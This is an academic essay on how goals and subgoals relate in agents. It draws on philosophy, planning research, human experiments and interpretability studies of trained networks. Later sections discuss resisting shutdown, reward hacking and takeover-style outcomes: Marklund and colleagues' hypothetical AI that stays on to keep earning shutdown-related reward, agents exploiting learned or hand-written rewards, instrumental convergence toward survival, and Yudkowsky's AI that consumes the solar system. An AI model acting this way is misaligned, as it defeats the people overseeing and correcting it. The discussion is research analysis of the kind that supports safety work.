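The idea of levels is familiar from research on vision. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) argued that we need to understand the nervous system at four nearly independent levels: the nature of a computation, the algorithm that carries it out, the mechanisms the algorithm uses, and the hardware. The Penguin Random House description of his later book, *Vision*, lists three levels, with no separate one for mechanisms.

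For the vault robot, the computation is to find actions that lead from its present state to the Vault. Forward search, goal regression and table lookup are different algorithms for doing this. The robot needs the key whichever algorithm it uses, because that need comes from the problem. The goal condition and the regularities in successful plans therefore both belong to Marr's top level, and they are compatible there.

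But the target view also includes a claim about the algorithm, that reasoning or search is meant to satisfy the goal condition. This is why the views differ on whether "have the key" is a subgoal in the exhaustive forward search. The argument from levels reconciles them only if the target view no longer includes that claim, at least for subgoals.

Newell drew a similar distinction within computing. He placed what he called the knowledge level above the symbol level, which contains programs and their data structures. At the knowledge level, an agent has only a body, knowledge and goals. It follows the principle of rationality, choosing an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals. An observer who knows the robot's goals and what it knows about the building can predict that it will fetch the key, without knowing its program.

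Newell defined a goal as knowledge of a state of affairs that the agent tries to bring about. This sounds like the target view, but he placed search at the symbol level. He also counted the relations between goals as knowledge. At the knowledge level, the connection between the key and the Vault is something the robot knows, whether or not it ever forms a separate subgoal of having the key.

The knowledge level often doesn't determine which action an agent will take. If several actions lead to the goal, Newell's rules treat them as equally acceptable unless the agent also has another goal, such as saving effort. Sometimes no extra rule will settle the choice. In Newell's example, from a story by Frank Stockton, a princess has to signal to her lover which of two doors to open. One leads to a tiger that will kill him, and the other leads to a beautiful woman he will have to marry. Even someone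 who knew everything the princess knew couldn't tell which door she would choose.

Newell called this radical incompleteness and concluded that whole ranges of behaviour can be described only at the symbol level. We can therefore treat the two views as compatible at the knowledge level only if we ignore the symbol level, where they disagree.

### Goals as real patterns

The regularity view can still make some claims about what the robot is like. Dennett (1991) argued in *Real Patterns* that a pattern can be real even if nothing inside the system explicitly represents it. His main subject was belief, but the argument also applies to goals.

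Dennett's simplest example is a picture made of 900 black or white dots, in ten rows of ninety. Someone could send it by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. If each row has ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, sending that rule takes far fewer bits. If a few dots break the rule, the sender can list them as exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows a more efficient description of the data than the complete list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

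We can apply this test to the robot in the vault example. It has a choice of actions in only three of the six states outside the Vault, with two options in each, so three bits are enough to describe everything it does on its way to the Vault. Picking out one of the seven facts as its goal would take almost as many bits, so describing the robot as having a goal saves almost nothing.

Suppose a robot moves through a building with 1,000 rooms and four doors in each room. Listing which door it takes in every room needs 2,000 bits, while naming its destination needs about ten. If the robot takes the shortest route, anyone with a map can work out the doors from the destination. By contrast, saying that the ball in the bowl is trying to reach the bottom is no shorter than saying that it rolls downhill.

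Dennett contrasted his view with that of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who thought that the patterns we see when we attribute beliefs to people must match brain structures written in an inner language. Dennett replied that a system can follow a good rule without representing it, as a bird's wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics. He claimed only to have shown that Fodor's view went beyond the evidence, not to have refuted it.

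Two more pictures show why it is hard to infer what produced a pattern. In one, a program printed sharp black and white bars and then added random noise. In the other, a program scattered black dots more thickly in some places than in others, and a second step made small groups of neighbouring dots match the majority. Both pictures show bars, but only the first program contained a rule for printing them. The edges of the bars are more often slightly out of place in the second picture, which gives some evidence of how each was made. A robot's mistakes might similarly show whether it has a stored target or a set of habits that usually produce the same result.

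Dennett also accepted that two observers could find different, equally real patterns in the same behaviour. One might say the robot wants to be in the Vault and treat its other trips as noise, while another might say it wants to patrol the building. Dennett thought there might be no further fact about which description is correct if both predict the robot's behaviour about equally well but fail on different occasions. Someone who holds the target view would expect to find the answer in the robot's program, and with STRIPS they could read the goal condition.

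Millhouse (2021) found it unclear how far Dennett's account implied that these patterns are real, and proposed a stricter test. Under this test, a physical system instantiates a pattern well if a short program can faithfully interpret the system as having it. A planner with a stored goal would probably do better on this test than a huge table of responses, because a short program could read the planner's goal directly, while a program that interpreted the table might have to work out where all those responses lead.

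### What remains in dispute

The views still disagree about whether an explicit representation of the goal causes the behaviour. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly. One uses the rules to search for the best move, and the other looks up every move in a table. They play identically until someone changes the rules so that three in a row loses. The searching program still plays perfectly, but the program using the table now loses to any competent opponent.

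The post concludes that we attribute a goal to a system partly to predict what it will do in new circumstances. It also says that search is neither necessary nor sufficient for being goal-directed, since a program could search for actions whose names begin with the letter A. One reader pointed out that somebody's goal must have gone into making the table. The reply was that the goal didn't have to be inside the program that used the table.

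This example suggests a way to test the target view. If a stored condition causes the behaviour, then changing only that condition should change the behaviour to match. A planner like STRIPS passes this test because it makes a new plan when given a new goal condition. A table has no single entry that could be changed to have this effect. Experiments on people and trained networks look for such conditions, but they are much harder to find in a brain or a network than in STRIPS.

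A goal that fails the test could still have effects. Dennett held that a pattern is a kind of cause if it supports reliable predictions. A restaurant sign reading "Free Lunch" draws more people in New York than in Tokyo, and its meaning predicts the size of the crowd better than its lettering does. Someone who holds the regularity view can therefore say that the robot fetched the key because it was trying to get into the Vault, without claiming that anything inside the robot represents the Vault.

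The views also suggest different accounts of how agents get their subgoals, either by deriving them afresh from a final goal or by recognising them from experience. Dennett cites Adriaan de Groot's research on chess, in which experts who looked briefly at a position could recall it very accurately if it came from a real game, but did much worse if the pieces were placed at random. This shows that experts recognise familiar arrangements, though someone could remember a position without knowing what to aim for in it.

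Many systems probably use both derivation and recognition. MOOSE derives its rules by goal regression during training, and afterwards only has to recognise when they apply. An agent that relies on recognition should respond quickly to a familiar lock but badly to a keypad. An agent that derives its subgoals should be slower, but should cope with the keypad as soon as it learns how keypads work.

The table gives each view's verdict on the cases above, with the regularity view amended as the replies require.

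| Case | Target view | Regularity view |
|---|---|---|
| Being in the Vault | a final goal, because the search has to satisfy it | a final goal only if another theory says so |
| Exhaustive search that fetches the key | doesn't have "have the key" as a subgoal | "have the key" is a subgoal in its plan |
| Fetching the key after the keypad is installed | a mistaken subgoal | a subgoal only in plans the robot expects to work |
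| Moon landing in 1961 | a goal, because people had described the outcome and were working towards it | takes the landing as given and finds subgoals in possible plans |
| Breathing on an ordinary errand | not a subgoal, because the condition is already met | not a subgoal, because it would happen anyway |
| Breathing in a smoke-filled corridor | a subgoal once the person starts trying to get air | a subgoal even before the person notices the smoke |
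| The empty hook | not a subgoal, because no later action needs it | not a subgoal, because it doesn't help cause success |
| Squaring the circle | a goal that no state satisfies | a pattern only in plans that people expected to work |
| The Apollo 13 adapter | a subgoal, because the engineers set out to achieve it | a subgoal, because many possible plans depended on it |
| Playing from a table of moves | no goal in the program, though its designer had one | a goal, if attributing one gives a shorter description of its play |

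## How subgoals depend on final goals, and how they come loose

Suppose a guard unlocks the Vault before the robot sets out. The robot is in the Hall and has never held the key, but it now needs only one action, Enter Vault. Does it still fetch the key?

A planner that works backwards does not. Goal regression starts from "in Vault", goes back one step to {in Hall, unlocked}, finds both facts already true and stops, so it never forms the condition "have the key". On the target view, the subgoal lapses because the planner's reasoning no longer produces it.

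A robot that relies on a stored pattern may fetch the key anyway. If "get into the Vault" triggers the usual five actions, the robot walks to the Closet, takes the key, comes back, and gets stuck at Unlock, which works only on a locked door. Macro-operators and options can fail in the same way because they are also stored patterns. "Have the key" is no longer a subgoal on the regularity view either, because one successful plan now leaves it out. But the robot may still follow a pattern it learned from earlier plans, even after the facts that made the pattern useful have changed.

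Neither result is guaranteed. A planner that made its plan before the guard arrived and doesn't check it again will also go to the Closet. MOOSE stores patterns, yet it would walk straight into the Vault, because regression left "locked" among the conditions of its five-action rule. That rule therefore doesn't apply, while the one-action rule does. The result depends on whether the system keeps the reason for a subgoal or can work it out again.

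### Where a subgoal gets its value

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length design for an AI that would benefit people, describes in detail how subgoals depend on supergoals. Other writers call supergoals terminal goals and subgoals instrumental goals. A goal below the supergoal can be the parent of one goal and the child of another. For example, driving to work is the parent of getting into the car and the child of doing one's job, which is a child of making money.

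Much as in Yudkowsky's 2002 definition, a child goal gets its desirability from its parent, so its desirability changes when the parent's does. In one of his examples, doing A is worth 23.75 and not doing it is worth 8.94, which gives A an advantage of 14.81. An event with an 83% chance of leading to A then has a desirability of 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If something else changes and the advantage falls to 10.06, the event's desirability falls to 8.35, although the event itself hasn't changed.

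The unlocked door is an extreme case of this. The robot can now get in with or without the key, so the desirability of having the key falls to zero.

Yudkowsky described subgoals as "cached intermediate states between decisions and supergoals". With enough computing power, a mind could do without them and predict how well each possible action would serve the final goal. Even the chess computer Deep Blue, which by his account examined a billion moves a second, couldn't follow every line of play to a win or a loss. It therefore scored positions partly by counting pieces, although pieces matter only as a means to winning.

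He recommended what he called a cleanly causal goal system, which contains only decisions, supergoals and beliefs. A subgoal in such a system is only a belief about what leads to what. It has no value of its own, so it can't compete with the final goal. If the robot learns that the door is open, it doesn't have to weigh the key against the Vault or overcome any attachment to the key.

### When subgoals disappear from the mathematics

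Yudkowsky's later essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) gives an everyday example. Someone wants chocolate, so they plan to drive to the supermarket and put their car keys in their pocket. Then they hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, so they take the keys out again and order a chocolate pizza. Most people drop the whole chain of subgoals at once, without thinking about it.

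The essay also gives a formal version, which uses a list of outcomes, a list of actions, a utility for each outcome, and the probability of each outcome given each action. Suppose someone's sister has pneumonia, and her survival has a utility of 1 and her death 0. Her chance of living is 90% with penicillin and 30% without it. The expected utility is therefore 0.9 for giving penicillin and 0.3 for not giving it, so the system gives her penicillin.

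This calculation has no subgoals. Actions lead directly to outcomes, and the penicillin has no utility. Subgoals reappear only when the system represents the steps in between and those steps have the regularity described in Yudkowsky's 2002 definition of a subgoal. Without that regularity, he wrote, the planner should discard the subgoal. For example, someone who needs to get into their car to drive it wouldn't tear off the door with a steam shovel, because getting in that way doesn't lead to driving.

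The two views can be combined. A regularity explains why a subgoal is worth having, and the final goal determines when to drop it. If the robot still fetches the key when the door is open, it is making a mistake. The regularity view must explain why this is a mistake, and it can if it distinguishes the regularity in the world from the robot's record of it.

Yudkowsky thought people handle the distinction between final goals and subgoals well in practice but badly in argument. English uses the same word, "want", in "I want to save my sister's life" and "I want to give her penicillin", and he suspected that the brain doesn't mark the difference clearly either. One mistake he described is thinking that a creature whose only final goal was to spread its genes would starve unless it also valued food for its own sake. By the same reasoning, people would never get into their cars unless they valued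 opening car doors for its own sake.

### How a subgoal can damage its final goal

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky used the term "subgoal stomp" for cases where pursuing a subgoal damages the final goal. In his main example, someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. The AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware to work on it, killing everyone, including the person who wanted the proof.

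This can happen in two main ways. One is that the AI doesn't look far enough ahead. Checking every consequence of every idea would take too long, so Yudkowsky suggested using quick local rules to think of plans and then checking the finished plan once, all the way to the final goal, before acting. The AI could use simple signs, such as how many grams of matter an action would affect, to decide which plans need the most careful check.

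A subgoal can also come loose when the designer makes it a final goal. Checking plans against that goal doesn't help. If the goal is to prove a theorem, a plan that yields a proof and destroys the solar system would pass. The person who asked for the proof wanted it as one part of their life, and that context was lost when the proof became the final goal.

A subgoal can also become a habit. Suppose a programmer asks an AI for the time every evening between 6:22 and 6:53 for eight weeks, and then asks at 7:13. An AI that had got used to starting its answer with "six" might reply "six-thirteen". Yudkowsky chose an error that no person would make so that readers could analyse the problem without imagining the AI as a human. His remedies included recording which subgoal each shortcut depends on, so that the system can cancel the shortcut when the subgoal no longer applies.

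An agent may have a final goal that it can achieve once and for all. After that, no action serves the goal better than any other. Yudkowsky thought that the agent might simply stop, act at random, or pursue an old subgoal it had failed to cancel. For example, a robot that had already reached the Vault might go looking for the key.

Yudkowsky expected such mistakes to become rarer as AIs became more intelligent, because an AI would see that they harmed its final goal and would try to prevent them. This is reasonable for an AI that keeps its final goal separate and records what each subgoal is for. But he was describing a design that nobody had built, and a system that learns by trial and error may have no such records.

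### The constraints that come with a subgoal

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) make a more recent argument about the context lost in the Riemann example in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*. They ask readers to imagine someone who cares only about baking one chocolate cake. That person doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done.

The cook has milk, eggs and flour but no cocoa, so getting cocoa becomes a subgoal. A melted oven, broken eggs or spilled milk would now matter, because they would make it harder to bake the cake. A subgoal therefore carries an implicit constraint against making the plan's other subgoals much harder. This constraint isn't part of the condition "have cocoa", which is true in the same states whether cocoa is a means or an end. Similarly, a robot that wanted nothing but the key might use up its battery getting it, while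 a robot that wanted the key only as a means would not.

The second example is a restaurant whose chefs all want it to succeed in the long run. A chef who bakes a cake there doesn't know what later customers will order, so the constraints cover a wide range of possible dishes. The chef also has to leave the eggs where the others will look for them, or tell them where they are. Every chef needs clean plates, counter space and money. A chef who cared only about this one cake would grab as much of these as possible, but one baking it for the restaurant would leave them for the others, and might even clean a counter.

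Wentworth and Lorell then went much further and suggested that a designer might be able to leave out the final goal and build an AI that has only instrumental goals. They reasoned that if nearly all goals depend on the same few resources, an agent that avoided interfering with those resources would rarely get in anyone's way, whatever its final goal was. They hoped that such an AI would be corrigible, meaning that it would let people understand, correct and stop it. They offered this as a research direction and had no formal definition of the constraints the AI would follow.

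In a reply to the post, Max Harms accepted that an agent wants its own subprocesses to be correctable, much as it wants to control its own limbs, but he doubted that the rest of the post's argument followed.

- The chefs cooperate because they want the same thing. Any two agents who knew that they shared an end would coordinate, so the example doesn't show that instrumental goals are special.
- The important question is whether people can build an AI that remains like a limb when it is far more powerful than they are.
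- An AI that pursued only widely useful subgoals might turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. Harms saw no reason for it to respect anyone whose final goals were different.

One author answered that the hope lay in the constraints rather than the resources. The AI could build batteries, but only in ways that didn't obstruct other plans, and it would leave the batteries available for others to use. Harms found this idea new and useful. In his restatement, a planner can protect its final goal while working on a subgoal either by checking each action against the final goal or by keeping to changes that are small, local and reversible, and an agent without a final goal can use only the second method.

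He still expected constraints to be either too easy to get around or so strict that they paralysed the agent. An agent that has only constraints may also have nobody to ask when it is unsure, unlike an agent that answers to someone. Other readers pointed out that a head chef who closes the restaurant to renovate it is acting for the good of the restaurant, even though the other chefs temporarily can't work. They also noted that the chefs' constraints do little to keep the kitchen comfortable for cockroaches.

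The cockroach objection seems to me the hardest to answer, but the claim about the cake survives all of these objections. Pursuing a subgoal in a way that obstructs other parts of the plan defeats the subgoal's purpose, which is why Pollock's planner already protects later steps. But these constraints come from the plan and last only as long as it does, so the oven is protected only until the cake is done.

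### Rewarding the means

A learning system can fail to distinguish means from ends without anyone intending it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) begins with the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. If she likes vegetables, the assistant should cook more of them, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

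The paper distinguishes the reward of a state, which is what it is worth in itself, from its value, which also counts the rewards that it is likely to lead to. A learned reward function *r̂* conflates the two if, after rescaling,

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

for some β greater than 0 and at most 1. Here *r* is the true reward and $V_*$ is the value of each state under the best policy. If β is 0.03, the learned function is 97% reward and 3% value.

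Their example has three states, which fit a repeated version of the vault errand. The robot waits until a key turns up, which has a small probability ε at each step. Holding the key costs 1 per step. From there the robot can enter the Vault, which earns a large reward *M* and sends it back to waiting, or it can stay where it is and keep holding the key. The best policy always moves on, and its average reward per step is

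$$\frac{\varepsilon(M-1)}{1+2\varepsilon}.$$

With ε = 0.01 and *M* = 100, this is about 0.97. The worst possible average is −1, which the robot gets by holding the key forever.

Holding the key has a reward of −1, but its value is about 97 higher than that of waiting, because the Vault is only one step away. Mixing in 3% of that value raises the learned reward for holding the key to about 1.9. The robot can collect 1.9 at every step by standing still with the key, but would average only about 1.0 per step by going into the Vault and waiting for another key. So it stands still, and its true reward averages −1 per step.

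Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens in their example for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however slight, if *M* is large enough and ε small enough. They also show how a common method of learning rewards can produce the conflation. The method assumes that people choose between short stretches of behaviour by the rewards they contain. If people also consider where each stretch leads, and the learner compares single steps, then with unlimited data it learns the value function itself, give or take a constant. In the three-state example, the robot then gets stuck whenever

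$$M > \frac{1+\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2}{1-\varepsilon^2},$$

which for ε = 0.01 means any *M* above about 1.01.

The example is so sensitive because the agent can't return often to the high-reward state and can easily remain in a state that has high value but a reward well below average. The first condition doesn't hold in the ordinary vault problem, where the robot can stay in the Vault indefinitely, so a small bonus for the key wouldn't keep it out. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and the paper acknowledges that its definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings.

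There is some evidence from video games, however. In an earlier experiment, Ibarz and others trained an agent to play Montezuma's Revenge using a learned reward function. The player has to climb a ladder to get a key. The learned function gave a high reward near the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. Hand-written rewards can have the same effect. In a boat-racing game, an agent that earned points for hitting targets along the course circled back to the same targets repeatedly and never finished the lap.

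This failure differs from habit. When the door is already open, a robot that fetches the key out of habit will stop if it checks what the key is for. But a robot that has learned to value the key will still fetch it after checking, because it finds that having the key scores well.

### Strategies that harden into goals

A more radical view is that minds have no sharp line between means and ends. It starts from an analogy with evolution, which doesn't divide genes into those that help an organism reproduce and those that the organism exists to pass on. The genes for chlorophyll hardly change while others evolve around them, because they came early and so many later genes depend on them that a change would break too much. That stability could make them look like genes that the organism exists to pass on.

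On this view, human values develop similarly. A child starts with a few wants and finds ways to satisfy them. Some of these strategies become fixed, and the child then finds further strategies to serve them. Suppose a caretaker has fetched the key every morning for years, and has arranged the day's route, the tea break and a friendship around the walk to the Closet. Fetching the key may have begun as a means, but giving it up would now disrupt much else. We could ask which goals most influence the others and which are easiest to replace, instead of asking which are final.

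This account is probably incomplete. Many people do a job for decades without coming to love it, and people sometimes love an activity the first time they try it, before it has served any purpose. Beliefs also affect means and ends differently. Someone who eats spinach only for their health will stop if they learn that it isn't healthy, while someone who likes the taste has no such reason to stop. This difference exists even if many goals fall somewhere in between.

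Whether hardening is good is also a separate question. A company's founders may hire managers to serve its purpose and later find that the managers have purposes of their own. If the founders could have prevented this without any drawback, they probably would have. A defender of the view can reply that preventing it always has drawbacks, because an agent too limited to reconsider everything has to give its subgoals some independence.

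### Instrumental convergence as a pattern across plans

Instrumental convergence is the claim that plans for very different final goals share many steps. Staying in operation is the standard example, and Marklund and colleagues quote Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". In 2001, Yudkowsky called such steps convergent subgoals and said the most obvious one was becoming more effective.

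Earlier, we counted facts in successful plans while keeping the goal fixed and varying the starting state. To look for convergence, we can instead start every plan at state 1 and vary the goal. The table shows which facts must become true, on the way or at the end, when each of the other six reachable states is the final goal.

| Final goal | In Closet | Has key | Unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 2 | yes | no | no |
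| State 3 | yes | yes | no |
| State 4 | yes | yes | no |
| State 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| State 6 | yes | yes | yes |
| State 7 | yes | yes | yes |
| **Total** | **6 of 6** | **5 of 6** | **3 of 6** |

An observer who knew nothing about the robot's goal could therefore predict that it will fetch the key. The exception is when the goal is state 2, in which the robot is in the Closet without the key. Taking the key would make that goal impossible, because the robot can never put it down. The totals also depend on which goals we include and how likely we think each one is.

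Yudkowsky similarly noted that an agent whose final goal is to end its own existence won't adopt survival as a subgoal, and that an agent that can permanently complete its goal has no use for survival afterwards. He argued that a subgoal has no special force in a particular mind just because it is common across possible minds. This fits the target view, on which each planner derives a subgoal from its own final goal and drops it when that goal doesn't need it.

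One proposal is that convergent steps all leave behind a better planner with the same goal, usually the agent's own future self. Learning improves the planner's knowledge, resources give it more options, and survival keeps it in existence. An agent that can't reach its goal directly can leave the problem to a later self that is better placed to solve it.

This unification is neat, but it depends on defining "planner" very broadly, to include anything that behaves roughly as if it were planning. A robot with a perfect table of responses can't improve its planning, yet it would still keep its battery charged. We could also reverse the proposal and say that better planning is useful because it helps an agent use its resources. An agent that only ever improved its plans would never achieve anything, so it has to act on its final goal when it can.

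Convergence matters most for subgoals that come loose from their final goals. A system that learns from many different tasks will encounter the steps those tasks share more often than any particular goal, so those steps are the most likely to become habits or final goals themselves. An agent can also keep its resources and stay alive indefinitely, which is one of the two features that made the three-state example so sensitive. This is a prediction from the theory and doesn't show that any trained system has come to value survival for its own sake.

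An agent could even avoid shutdown because shutting down was the goal. In a hypothetical case from Marklund and colleagues, a person wants an AI to shut itself down, and the AI learns a reward function that also gives some credit for steps towards shutdown. Shutting down would stop it earning credit, so it stays on and keeps taking those steps.

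## What experiments on people and trained networks show

The target view predicts that an agent represents its goal separately from its knowledge of how to reach it. If an experimenter replaced "be in the Vault" with another goal inside the robot and changed nothing else, the whole plan should change to match, including the early steps.

If the regularity view is right and agents learn subgoals from experience, they should place subgoals at steps many plans share and keep using those subgoals even when something else would be better. For example, if the robot has run hundreds of errands with the Closet key and someone then hangs a spare key in the Hall, the robot should still tend to go to the Closet.

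Evidence for one prediction doesn't rule out the other. A planner that searches for a target also passes through the steps that all successful plans share, and a network could store a goal but reach it by following familiar patterns.

### Where people put their subgoals

In *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (2014), Solway, Diuk and colleagues first worked out which subgoals a person ought to use. They simulated learners in a set of rooms joined by doorways. A learner with ready-made routines for reaching the doorways found the shortest route much faster than one with no routines. A learner with routines for reaching the corners was much slower than either.

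One analysis assumed that an agent faces many tasks in an unpredictable order and can reuse its routines. A set of subgoals scored well if a large share of the possible ways to fill in the agent's choices produced the right behaviour on every task.

For example, suppose ten errands begin with the same three choices, each with three options. Without a routine, an agent choosing at random has a 1 in 3³⁰ chance, or about 1 in 206 trillion, of getting all 30 choices right. With a routine, it has to get the three choices right once and then pick the routine from four options on each errand, which has a chance of 1 in 3³ × 4¹⁰, or about 1 in 28 million. If only one errand used the routine, having it would lower the chance from 1 in 27 to 1 in 108. On the regularity view, comparing these chances shows exactly when a shared pattern is worth storing.

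Solway and his co-authors then ran four experiments on how people choose routes.

- Forty people learned a town of ten locations without seeing a map. They only practised naming each location's three neighbours. They then chose a site for a bus stop that they could jump to during later deliveries. After an adjustment for chance, they put the two locations that connected the halves of the town first 4.4 times as often as the others.
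- Ten people learned a town of 19 locations with a single bottleneck, this time with a map. When they had to click on every location along a shortest route, in any order, they tended to click on the bottleneck first.
- Twenty-one people answered questions such as "If you had to navigate from A to B, would you go through C?" They answered correctly faster when C was the bottleneck, even when the answer was no.
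- Thirty-five people solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between posts. Some problems had two equally short solutions, one of which crossed between major regions of the puzzle once and the other twice. Seventeen people mostly took the first and seven mostly took the second.

The bus stop result fits both views. The bottleneck is the best site for someone who doesn't know where the deliveries will go, so a planner with the goal "save steps" would choose it too. The Tower of Hanoi result somewhat favours the regularity view, because both solutions reach the goal in the same number of moves, so the goal gives no reason to prefer either. But a planner penalized for keeping subgoals in memory would show the same preference, which is how Solway and colleagues arrived at their prediction.

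### The cost of thinking

*Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) added the effort of planning to the account. In its example, someone has to get from work to the post office and doesn't know the way, but knows a café in between. Suppose the direct route is 5 steps long and takes 40 steps of mental search to find. A route past the café is 7 steps long but takes only 12 steps of search. Walking and search together come to 45 steps for the direct route and 19 for the café route, so the longer walk is the better choice.

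Formally, let *R*(*s*, *z*) be minus the expected length of the route from *s* to a subgoal *z*, minus the expected search time. Given a set of subgoals *Z* and a final goal *g*, the value of being at *s* is

$$V_Z^g(s) = \max_{z \in Z \cup \{g\}} \bigl[R(s,z) + V_Z^g(z)\bigr], \qquad V_Z^g(g) = 0.$$

The best set of subgoals has the highest average value over all the tasks the person might face, so which set is best depends on how the person searches. In one simple grid, a subgoal at the halfway point sped up two systematic search methods but slowed a random walk, which often reached the goal without passing through the subgoal.

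To test this, the researchers needed problems on which the theories disagree. An obvious bottleneck does not distinguish the theories, because nearly all of them choose it. The researchers compared the theories on all 11,117 connected networks of eight locations and randomly chose 30 of those suitable for an experiment. Of the 952 people who completed it online, 806 navigated well enough to be included.

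Each participant made 30 longer journeys, mixed with short ones to neighboring locations. The short journeys kept the most useful locations from also being the most visited. Participants then answered three kinds of question: which location they would visit on the way from A to B, which they would set as a subgoal, and which they would choose for instant teleportation.

One competing model was betweenness centrality, which measures how often a location appears on the shortest routes between all pairs of locations. With the Vault unlocked, the robot's three rooms have six shortest routes, counting both directions. The Hall is on all six, and the Closet and the Vault are on four each.

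The table shows how much better each model predicted the answers than random choice did, measured by a likelihood-ratio statistic. Higher values mean better predictions, but values can only be compared within a column.

| Model | Subgoal | On the way | Teleportation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness centrality | 5,598 | 4,666 | 307 |
| Planning cost, deepening search | 5,183 | 3,941 | 156 |
| Planning cost, breadth-first search | 4,413 | 3,403 | 55 |
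| Solway and colleagues | 3,930 | 3,073 | 114 |
| Tomov and colleagues | 3,679 | 3,056 | 102 |
| How often the person had visited | 3,223 | 2,673 | 103 |
| Number of neighbours | 2,534 | 1,923 | 116 |
| Planning cost, random walk | 687 | 1,822 | 40 |

Deepening search looks one step ahead, then two, and so on, remembering only the current route. Breadth-first search also works outwards but remembers every location it has visited. The fifth model comes from *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* (Tomov, Yagati and colleagues, 2020), which proposed that people group locations into clusters and plan between clusters.

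Betweenness centrality measures only what possible plans share, so its first place favours the regularity view. The low score for past visits suggests that people weren't just naming the places they had been to most often, but were picking out something closer to a pattern in possible routes, including routes they had never taken. How they did so is unclear, since calculating betweenness exactly requires the shortest routes between all pairs of locations. Correa and colleagues suggested that people use something like betweenness as a shortcut for estimating how much computation planning takes. This is plausible because betweenness agrees closely with the second model.

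That second model also fits the view that goals are search targets. In it, a person searches for a way to reach each subgoal, and a subgoal is useful because it shortens the search. The regularity explains which subgoals people choose, and the model assumes that people then treat those subgoals as targets.

The answers are also only weakly related to what people did. When several shortest routes were available, people had taken one through the subgoal they later named 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.5% expected from random choice. The instructions encouraged them to set subgoals. Neither study tested the regularity view's more distinctive prediction, that people reuse a subgoal when another route would be better. Solway's Tower of Hanoi problems offered two equally good solutions, and Correa's comparison of subgoals with routes used only the shortest routes.

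A more recent paper, *Learning to Decompose*, reports that neural networks learning to find routes through graphs develop subgoal preferences like people's. This supports the idea that such preferences can be learned without a programmer supplying a rule for choosing subgoals.

### Plans inside a Sokoban-playing network

Researchers can't directly change a subgoal in a person's brain, but they can change the internal activity of a neural network. They usually start with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from that activity. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. For example, probes could predict many future outputs of a program that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though the program doesn't plan. To show that the network uses the information, researchers have to change it and see whether the network's behaviour changes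 to match.

Jenner and colleagues (2024) found evidence of look-ahead in a chess-playing network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) describe that work as narrower than a study of planning as a whole. They attempted the broader study with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four marked squares in a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

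Their network had learned by trial and error from 250 million moves, with no explicit model of the game and no programmed search. They trained probes to predict, for each square, from which direction the player would next step onto it, if ever, and in which direction the player would next push a box off it, if ever. The probes did far better when given the network's internal activity than when given the board itself, which suggests that the network had already computed much of the answer.

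Together, the answers looked like a plan, with arrows connecting boxes to targets. In the examples Bush and his co-authors present, the arrows spread forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Sometimes a short route appeared first, and a longer one that worked then replaced it. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five moves, the decoded plan became more accurate during the wait.

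They then tried to change the network's plans. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They altered its activity to represent "never" along the short route and to point it towards the long one. The change counted as a success if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also altered its activity by a similar amount in random directions.

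| Route changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's, using the probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's, random change | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's, using the probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's, random change | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The decoded plans therefore strongly affect what the network does. This favours the target view over the idea that the network, like Pengi, only responds to each position as it arises. The backwards spread from targets also resembles goal regression, and the network still got the boxes onto their targets after losing its preferred route.

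But the experimenters changed only the route, not the goal. The goal condition in every level was that the boxes be on the targets, and the target squares were always visible. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the network has a separate representation of this condition, which an experimenter could replace with "boxes in the corners". The condition may instead be built into the way the network extends its plans.

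A follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), examined how the same kind of network does this and found that many of its channels directly represent a tendency to move in a given direction, either soon or later. It also analysed the small local filters that build up the plan. When the network applies a local rule for extending paths from targets and boxes across the whole board, the result could amount to a search. The network's search may therefore come from patterns it learned in training.

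### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To write the second line of a rhyming couplet, it could improvise until the last word and then find a rhyme, or it could choose the rhyme first and write a line that leads to it.

Lindsey and colleagues (2025, Transformer Circuits Thread) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. They gave it the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model wrote the second line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

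The researchers used a second model to break the first model's activity into features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the first model had written any of the second line. The researchers traced the influence of these features to the second line's last word and to the word "like", which sets up a comparison with a rabbit.

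When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led to "habit". They also took a feature for "green" from another poem and added it at the line break. In the carrot poem, such changes affected the last word only when made at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the model end the line with that word 70% of the time.

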